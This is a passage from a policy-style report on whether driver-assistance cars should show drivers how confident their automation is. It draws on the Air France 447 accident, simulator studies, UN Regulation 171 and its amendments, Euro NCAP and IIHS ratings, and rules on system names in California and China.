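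The driver also has to know what each confidence level means for the mode. Someone who takes medium to mean "good enough" will expect the car to keep steering after the next fall in confidence, and will be as surprised as a driver with no display when it stops. This gets harder as the levels multiply. If lane centring and cruise control each have three levels, the driver has nine combinations to interpret. Rushby suggests that if the simplest adequate belief model needs many states, the system may be too complex for people to operate reliably.

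What a driver learns in one car may also be wrong in another. A "medium" confidence reading, for example, might be one step from standby in one make and two steps in another. Rushby proposes testing the beliefs that pilots learn on one aircraft type against the behaviour of another, to find what they need to relearn. Carmakers could test drivers' beliefs about confidence displays in the same way.

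Finally, the confidence estimate has to cover the causes of failure. If it misses one, the car can fail without warning even when the driver knows which mode it is in and understands the reading. Teaching the driver more about the levels would not help. The driver would have to notice the failure by watching the road, or the carmaker would have to measure the missing cause.

A display that meets all three conditions lets a driver predict mode changes and the failures the display covers, but only if the driver pays attention to it. Rushby acknowledges that the method does not address excessive demands on attention. In the health-bar experiment, two of six drivers missed the change that mattered, and a search that assumed they had seen it would have found no problem.

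### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded in its final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls raised the nose. Within about a minute the aircraft was entering a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift.

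The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. When all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats its measurements of the wings' angle to the air as invalid, and the stall warning cannot sound. The designers did this to prevent spurious warnings, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to work.

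| Aircraft | Airspeed readings | Stall warning | What a pilot might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying normally | Valid | Silent | No stall, correctly |
| Stalled | At least one above 60 knots | Sounding | A stall, correctly |
| Stalled | All below 60 knots | Silent | No stall, **wrongly** |

Silence could therefore mean either normal flight or a deep stall. Lowering the nose, the right response to a stall, brought the warning back because it made the measurements valid again. According to the BEA, the pilot appears to have reacted at least twice by raising the nose, which stopped the warning.

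The warning's repeated stops and starts do not explain why the crew failed to respond in the first 54 seconds, when it was working as designed. The pilots never mentioned the warning aloud, and the BEA suggests that brief earlier warnings may have led them to doubt it. The BEA thinks recovery was probably no longer possible by the time the captain returned from a rest break, just as the continuous warning stopped. But it says the stops and starts certainly made the situation more confusing for him.

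The flight director, which displays green bars showing how to move the controls, may also have misled the pilot earlier. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became inconsistent, and returned automatically when the conditions for displaying them were met again. The BEA argues that this made them more credible, because their return implied that their guidance was valid. The bars had in effect become a confidence signal, but they had returned in a different mode, with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute, and the pilot may have followed them.

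The accident is also an argument for an explicit confidence signal. The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeeds were inconsistent, but the crew saw messages only about the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The BEA listed the lack of a clear display of this inconsistency as a factor in the accident and recommended studying a dedicated warning. It also recommended reviewing how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds and whether a pilot should have to switch the flight director back on.

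A lane-centring display could have a similar fault if dirt on the camera prevented the system from computing its confidence. A blank display could suggest that nothing is wrong, and one that kept the last reading could go on showing high confidence. The display therefore needs a separate message for "no valid estimate". Designers should also consider that drivers may take the return of the reading as permission to stop watching the road.

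### What drivers understand from a display

There is very little evidence on how often people misread confidence displays in this way. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, a literature review, found that mode awareness did not yet appear to be a focus of research on automated driving. The main experiments on confidence displays measured takeovers, gaze and trust, but not how often drivers were wrong about the mode with and without a display.

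A French simulator experiment came closest to testing whether a confidence signal affects mode confusion. Forty people drove with lane centring and cruise control in three sessions over three weeks. Some had a basic display of which functions were on. The others also saw a cloud that turned yellow and then red as the automation approached a limit, with a message explaining why. This second group also got sounds and steering-wheel signals when functions switched on or off, so any benefit may not have come from the cloud.

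All the drivers had read a tutorial on the automation's limits. They later rated statements about the automation, and the researchers scored their understanding out of 10. Drivers with the fuller interface averaged 6.2 on whether the automation could handle every bend, while the others averaged 4.3. The averages were only 3.8 and 2.0 on whether cruise control could always brake enough to match the car ahead. The interface made no significant difference to what drivers knew about fog or missing lane markings.

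The researchers suggest that drivers may not have noticed how the display distinguished losing lane centring alone from losing both functions. That would be the kind of misreading the two-machine analysis is designed to detect, but they didn't test this explanation directly. Warnings about fog and missing markings also lasted only three seconds, which may have been too short for drivers to read them.

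Better knowledge did not reliably improve driving. The fuller interface did not significantly change how well drivers controlled the car after the automation disengaged in bends, in traffic jams or where markings were missing. The researchers report that it improved lane keeping in fog, but in their published averages drivers with the fuller interface were further from the centre of the lane (0.43 metres) than drivers without it (0.29 metres). Trust rose more over the three weeks among drivers with the fuller interface, which is a slight worry given how little their driving seems to have improved.

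Other experiments, such as Kunze's test of light strips, checked whether people could tell a display's levels apart. But a driver can correctly recognise "medium" and still not know that the next drop in confidence will turn off the automated steering.

Researchers could test for mode confusion directly by pausing a simulated drive at unpredictable moments and asking drivers whether the car is steering, whether it would keep steering if its confidence fell one level, and what could make it leave the lane without warning. Comparing the answers of drivers with and without a confidence display would show which mistakes the display prevents and which it causes. Some pauses should come when the display lags or the car is following the wrong line, because a test with a perfect display would miss both dangerous mismatches in the lane-centring example.

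## What vehicle regulations and consumer ratings require

Regulators and rating bodies have detailed rules on what a driver assistance system must communicate to its driver. The rules cover the system's current mode, its limits and the name its maker gives it. None of the rules described here requires the system to show how confident it is.

### UN Regulation 171

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets minimum requirements for driver control assistance systems, the regulation's term for Level 2 systems. UNECE hosts the forum where governments agree on such regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks them, 61 parties apply this one. These parties recognise one another's approvals, so a carmaker generally needs approval from only one authority. The United States and China are outside this arrangement.

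Under the regulation, a system that the driver has switched on is either active or on stand-by. An active system "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver. A system on stand-by is not controlling the car, because it is waiting to start or has detected that it is outside a boundary.

The definition of "active" therefore depends on the system's own assessment. The car that followed an old line out of its lane at roadworks would still count as active because it had not detected a problem, so an indicator showing "active" would be correct.

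The carmaker declares the boundaries, such as a minimum visibility or a type of road. Paragraph 5.3.5 sets out the duties that apply to these boundaries.

| Situation | Duty |
|---|---|
| The system identifies that it is approaching a boundary | Inform the driver "with appropriate lead time" |
| The system identifies that it has exceeded a boundary | Go to stand-by, notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way |
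| The system exceeds a boundary that it can normally detect, but misses it | No notice, because the system must only "aim to detect" boundaries |
| The system cannot detect the boundary at all | No notice, but the carmaker must document this and justify why the system is still safe |
| The system is within its boundaries, but its confidence is low | No specific duty |

The words "aim to" weaken the duty to detect boundaries. According to the regulation's introduction, "shall" marks a requirement the system must always meet, while "shall aim to" marks one it should generally meet but might sometimes fail to meet. A car that failed to detect one patch of fog would therefore not necessarily break the rule.

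The system can fail without warning when it crosses a boundary it cannot detect. The carmaker has to describe how the system behaves if it stays active beyond its boundaries, and demonstrate this where reasonable, so the approval authority should learn about many of these silent failures. Drivers may not. The carmaker must give them free information about the system's boundaries, but the required topics do not specifically include which boundaries the system cannot detect, which would be one of the most useful things for a supervisor to know.

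The regulation gives no figure for "appropriate lead time", which is understandable because a car with a map can predict the end of a motorway much earlier than a bank of fog. Without a figure, however, two cars that give very different amounts of warning could both be approved.

### Status and boundary notices

Paragraph 5.5 requires the system to inform the driver whether it is active or on stand-by, what manoeuvre it is making or has planned, and whether the driver needs to do something. The system must also report detected failures and any boundaries it has reached or detected ahead. Its messages must be unambiguous and timely, and the most urgent must take priority.

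Carmakers must design the interface so that it does not cause mode confusion with other systems in the car. The status indicator must look clearly different from that of any automated driving system, so that a driver does not mistake Level 2 for Level 3. Carmakers must also have strategies to ensure mode awareness and avoid over-reliance.

These paragraphs require notices about status and boundaries, but not a graded confidence value. The lane-centring system described earlier dropped to stand-by when its confidence fell below 40, so the required status indicator would look the same at 95 and at 45. At 45, the driver would get a notice only if the system had identified an approaching boundary, and confidence may be low for another reason. A carmaker could add a confidence display voluntarily, but would have to explain its signals to the approval authority.

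Another rule could make a dashboard display awkward to use. Above 10 km/h, the system must prompt drivers to look at the road once they have looked away from areas relevant to driving for 5 seconds. The original text does not count the dashboard or instrument panel as such an area, so a driver who studied a confidence bar for 5 seconds would get the prompt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a draft change would count the dashboard as relevant for at most 3 seconds. Either version favours displays that drivers can read at a glance or notice in their peripheral vision.

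If the driver keeps looking away, the system must intensify the request within another 3 seconds. It must issue a takeover request (a "direct control alert" in the regulation) within the next 5 seconds. It must begin its response to an unavailable driver, which brings the car to a safe stop, within 18 seconds of the driver first looking away. At 130 km/h, the car would travel 650 metres in that time. These deadlines are long for an emergency, but they apply even when the system has detected nothing wrong with its own driving.

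### The amendments

The first major revision, called the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), the revision's main purpose is to let systems start manoeuvres themselves and operate without asking drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

The 01 series limits these freedoms. According to the Spanish text in BOE, Spain's official gazette, a car may start a manoeuvre by itself only on a motorway. It may not do so while it is omitting requests to hold the wheel, or within 7 seconds of asking the driver to look at the road.

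While parked, the car must also prompt the driver to confirm that they have read and understood the information about the system. The prompt must appear at least monthly, or at least every three months if the car can distinguish between users, but it need not be repeated if the car can establish that the driver has already responded. UNECE concedes that no regulation can guarantee that drivers read and understand this information. In the French simulator experiment, for example, many drivers misunderstood the automation's limits despite reading a tutorial.

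The 01 series makes some boundary duties more specific for cars that can start manoeuvres or skip hands-on requests. On a motorway, the system must aim to respond to roadworks, lane closures, toll stations and the end of the motorway. It can warn the driver, issue a takeover request or continue if it is able to. On other roads, a system that can start manoeuvres must issue a takeover request when it is approaching a boundary because the car may have to stop, give way or change lanes. This is much stronger than a duty to "inform", although the 01 series does not itself allow system-initiated manoeuvres off the motorway.

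The 02 series allows them. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposal to let systems start manoeuvres on other roads and while withholding hands-on requests, with stricter driver monitoring. Governments adopted the series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

Some governments had doubts beforehand. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes minutes from GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, in which Norway's representative welcomed the stricter driver monitoring but had reservations about the new freedoms, which might bring assistance systems too close to automated driving. A Level 2 car that does more by itself looks more like a Level 3 car, but its driver still has all the duties of Level 2, which could easily widen the expectation gap.

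China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative asked a similar question. The chair of the task force replied that each new series added uses for the systems and was not meant to correct safety problems. As recorded, the reply did not include such evidence. The working party's chair said it would welcome safety data from any country.

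The clearest change to boundary signalling in the 02 series is that the duty to respond to roadworks, toll stations and similar situations extends to "highway-like roads", according to a list of late edits from GlobalAutoRegs. Under the definition in GlobalAutoRegs, these are roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier or other separation between directions, and no junctions or marked pedestrian crossings at road level. Unlike motorways, they may be open to cyclists and pedestrians. No new confidence value appears in the published summaries.

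Governments had six months after the UN's notification to object to the 01 series. If the 02 series has the same objection period, it could not take effect before late December 2026. From 1 September 2029, countries may refuse approvals under the older series for cars that do not issue hands-on requests on highway-like roads.

The working party also sent smaller changes to the two older versions for a vote in November 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft for the 01 series rewrites the main boundary paragraph so that the system must leave active mode unless it is responding to an unavailable driver. The exception is sensible, because a system that is stopping the car for an unconscious driver should not switch off when it reaches a boundary. GlobalAutoRegs also lists changes to the same paragraph for the original version.

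Under the draft for the 01 series, a car that has been withholding hands-on requests on a highway-like road must also issue one at least 7 seconds before the highway-like section ends. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 250 metres in that time.

### Euro NCAP's scores

Consumer ratings can reward carmakers for exceeding the minimum set by regulations. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (version 1.2, July 2026) gives a car three scores out of 100. The vehicle assistance score measures how well the system controls speed and steering. The driver engagement score measures how well the car informs the driver and keeps them involved. The safety backup score covers sensor failures, unresponsive drivers and imminent collisions.

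The protocol caps the assistance score at the engagement score, so the total out of 200 is

$$\text{total} = \min(\text{vehicle assistance},\ \text{driver engagement}) + \text{safety backup}$$

Euro NCAP calls the capped figure "assistance competence", although it depends on more than how well the system drives. A car needs 160 points for a grade of very good, 140 for good, 120 for moderate and 100 for entry.

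Suppose a system called "Highway Pilot" drives well but engages the driver poorly. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Vehicle assistance | Driver engagement | Safety backup | Total | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 90 | 60 | 75 | 135 | Moderate |
| With better steering and cruise control | 100 | 60 | 75 | 135 | Moderate |
| Renamed "Highway Assist" | 90 | 70 | 75 | 145 | Good |

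Without the cap, the car would score 165 as tested and earn the top grade. The cap is a good way to counter complacency because the carmaker can't improve the rating through better steering and cruise control until driver engagement improves too.

The new name earns 10 points because it contains "assist". A name that contains neither "assist" nor a misleading term such as "auto" or "pilot" earns 5. The name is part of consumer information, which is worth 25 of the 100 engagement points. The other 15 consumer information points are for accurate marketing, a quick-start guide and a clear handbook. One misleading advertisement, such as a picture of a driver with hands off the wheel of a moving car, loses all 5 marketing points.

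System status is worth another 25. Of these, 20 are for a continuous indicator, which should be in the driver's line of sight, always on and green when assistance is active. The other 5 are for signalling a change. To earn them all, the car must change the indicator when assistance rises or falls, and add a sound or vibration when it falls. (Driver monitoring and the way the system shares the steering with the driver are worth 25 each.)

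Most of the status points are for showing the current mode. The protocol also scores an indicator for a vehicle ahead, which gives the driver a small check on the system's perception. If the display doesn't show a lorry that is in front of the car, cruise control may have missed it. But the protocol gives no status points for showing how confident the system is, or for warning the driver before assistance drops.

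The rule about green could also complicate a confidence display. Several of the experimental displays used green for high confidence and red for low. A car that combined one of these with Euro NCAP's indicator could show a green mode symbol beside a red confidence bar, and the driver might not know which to rely on.

The safety backup score includes the closest thing to a test of self-assessment. The laboratory covers each sensor in turn, and also covers half the view of cameras and lidar. When a sensor is covered while assistance is active, the car earns most of the points if the system switches off within 2 minutes, and the rest if it shows a visual warning within 5 minutes. A car can also pass by proving that it performs just as well without the sensor.

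Two minutes is a long time to steer with a blocked sensor, because a car at 70 miles per hour would travel almost 3.8 kilometres in that time, although the laboratory runs the test at low speed. A covered sensor is also a simpler problem than fog, glare or worn lane markings, which may leave the camera with a usable but misleading picture.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) connects these scores to the better-known star rating. A car that offers assisted driving gets driver-monitoring points towards its stars only if it earns at least half of the points for driver monitoring and at least half of those for shared steering. The protocol sets no such minimum for consumer information or system status, so a car with a misleading name and a poor status display could still qualify.

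Euro NCAP also lets the car relax its distraction warnings in easier conditions, for example by warning after a 4.5-second glance away from the road instead of a 3-second one. The warnings must remain as strict as they are in manual driving for at least one kind of situation where the driver's attention is critical, such as complex traffic. This should reduce annoyance, but the car has to recognise the situation. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, it may allow the longer glance when the driver needs to be watching the road.

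### American ratings and rules on names

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, rates the safeguards that partly automated cars use to keep drivers involved. It looks at whether the car monitors the driver's eyes and hands, how quickly its reminders escalate, and what the car does if the driver ignores them. It also wants drivers to start or confirm lane changes and the automation to be unavailable when seat belts are unfastened or crash-prevention features are off.

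When the IIHS published its first safeguard ratings in March 2024, it rated 11 of the 14 systems poor, two marginal, one acceptable and none good. These ratings mostly measure how the car supervises the driver. A car could do very well on the IIHS criteria without giving the driver a confidence signal, which would help them supervise the car by indicating how reliable it is.

The IIHS marks a system down if it changes lanes without the driver's agreement, while the UN, with the 02 series, has been widening the conditions in which a system may do so.

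American federal law has no equivalent of Regulation 171. NHTSA does not approve cars before sale. It relies on crash reports, defect investigations and recalls, as in its investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings. No federal rule specifically bans misleading names for Level 2 systems. When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation in April 2024, it warned that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overestimate the system and trust it too much, but it did not order Tesla to change the name.

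California has gone further and, since 2023, has barred carmakers and dealers from naming or marketing a partly automated feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The law also requires them to give buyers a clear description of the feature's functions and limits.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of deceptive advertising in 2022. In December 2025, it adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading, and it threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars. It dropped the threat in February 2026, after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state.

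Rules on system names address an early cause of the expectation gap, but a better name cannot help a driver judge whether the system will handle fog ahead.

### China's rules

China calls Level 2 "combined driver assistance". In April 2025, its industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do or advertise them with terms such as "autonomous driving". In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory standard for these systems, proposed to take effect in January 2027. The draft would require cars to monitor whether drivers have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

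At the January 2026 meeting of the UN working party, China's representative said the national standard was still in development and that China was watching Regulation 171 closely. The standard will not match the regulation everywhere. In May, China's expert said the idea of a "highway-like road" was incompatible with the country's road classification.

China has a separate mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), a report on China.org.cn, described it in June as complete and awaiting approval. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standard will strengthen requirements for user training and information to prevent misuse. The China.org.cn report says it is also meant to prevent excessive trust. The standard would address the supervisor's understanding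 as well as the car's signals, but training about limits did little by itself for the drivers in Hopkins's experiment.

### Takeover requests at Level 3

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3 automation for motorways and similar roads. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. The text on MarkLines, an automotive information site, requires an active system to manage all situations, including failures.

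The takeover requirements are stricter than at Level 2. If the system can predict the end of its operating conditions, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough to stop the car before that point if the driver does not respond. If something unexpected happens, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem. The request must intensify within 4 seconds, and the system must keep driving in the meantime.

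If the driver still does not respond, the car stops itself. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request begins before it starts to do so, but it may act sooner after a severe failure. That is longer than the 7 seconds Kunze's drivers had, or the 5 in the health-bar experiment. More importantly, the car does not depend entirely on the driver to take over.

A Level 3 system must ask the driver to take over when needed, so drivers do not have to judge when to resume control and have less need for a confidence display. They might still want one when deciding whether to start a film. The system can make the request only if it detects the problem, so silent failures remain possible.

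### The position in late 2026

In early December 2026, the original Regulation 171 and its 01 series were in force. The 02 series had been adopted, but its six-month objection period could not yet have ended. Euro NCAP was applying its 2026 protocols. The United States still had no federal display standard for Level 2 systems.

In June, governments had also adopted two broader sets of rules for automated driving: a UN regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, and a parallel global technical regulation that the United States and China helped to develop. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

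The next technical discussions may be more relevant to mode confusion. A December agenda published by GlobalAutoRegs includes the assessment of human-machine interfaces and transitions from automated driving to driver assistance. In such a transition, a car might switch from Level 3 to Level 2 but keep steering. The driver would feel almost no change in the car, but would immediately become responsible for the driving and have to supervise the system.

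### Whether to require a standard confidence display

None of the regulators or rating bodies discussed here has proposed a standard confidence display, though several have taken positions on related questions. Some researchers have argued for showing drivers a car's uncertainty.

The nearest official argument for standardising confidence signals comes from UNECE. The introduction to its Regulation 171 suggests a common standard for the interfaces, messages and signals of assistance systems, so that drivers could use different makes safely. It does not mention confidence, but the argument applies well to it, since drivers who change cars could misread a familiar confidence level if makes signalled it differently.

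Helldin et al. and Kunze et al. support displaying uncertainty because drivers in their experiments took over better when it was shown. Requiring such displays would fill a gap in Regulation 171, since drivers would learn that the system was uncertain even when it had not identified a boundary. However, the experiments support the general idea more than any particular design. A regulation based on Kunze's first experiment would have required the dashboard heartbeat display, which did worse than the later light strip and vibrating seat.

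This is a reason to keep the rules flexible, as UNECE does. Regulation 171 is meant to be "technologically neutral" and to allow a variety of assistance features. Carmakers can improve their displays without waiting for governments to amend a regulation, although drivers have to learn a different design for each make of car.

A proposal for a mandatory display would also face the demand for evidence that China and Norway made in their questions about the safety of assistance systems. Supporters of the display could offer mainly simulator experiments that lasted minutes or days and rarely included a failure at high confidence. Drivers already switch off warnings that annoy them, so a government that required another signal would need to know whether drivers would leave it on.

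Others want to limit the automation itself. In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, written for the European Transport Safety Council, Mütze (2024) argues that regulators should prohibit both functions at Level 2. In a system-initiated lane change, the driver would remain responsible for a manoeuvre that the car had chosen. The argument is not about confidence displays, but anyone who accepts it may prefer keeping drivers' hands on the wheel to giving them more information about a hands-off system.

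The hardest practical problem is that the same reading could mean different things in different cars. Suppose two cars both have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each kilometre. One displays its chance of getting through the next kilometre, 99.9%, and the other displays its chance of getting through the next 100 kilometres, about 90%. The second car looks much worse, although the two are equally competent. A standard symbol could make this more misleading, because drivers would assume it meant the same thing in every car.

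A useful standard would therefore have to define the measurement before specifying a symbol for it. It would need to specify what counts as a failure, the distance over which failures are counted, and how closely the readings must match results in fog, darkness and other difficult conditions. It could also require the signal to reach its lowest level when the system stops steering, and to give a separate message when there is no valid estimate. Carmakers could still choose between a bar, a light and a vibration.

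To enforce such a standard, regulators would need data on failures. Under Regulation 171, a collision counts as a "safety-critical occurrence" if it injures someone badly enough to need medical assistance or sets off devices such as airbags. If a car drifts out of its lane in fog without warning the driver, and the driver steers it back, that is a silent failure but not a safety-critical occurrence. The 02 series includes periodic reports with specific metrics, which could help if they cover such cases. Euro NCAP could start on a smaller scale by adding fog or worn lane markings to its sensor tests and awarding points to cars that warn the driver before they lose the lane.
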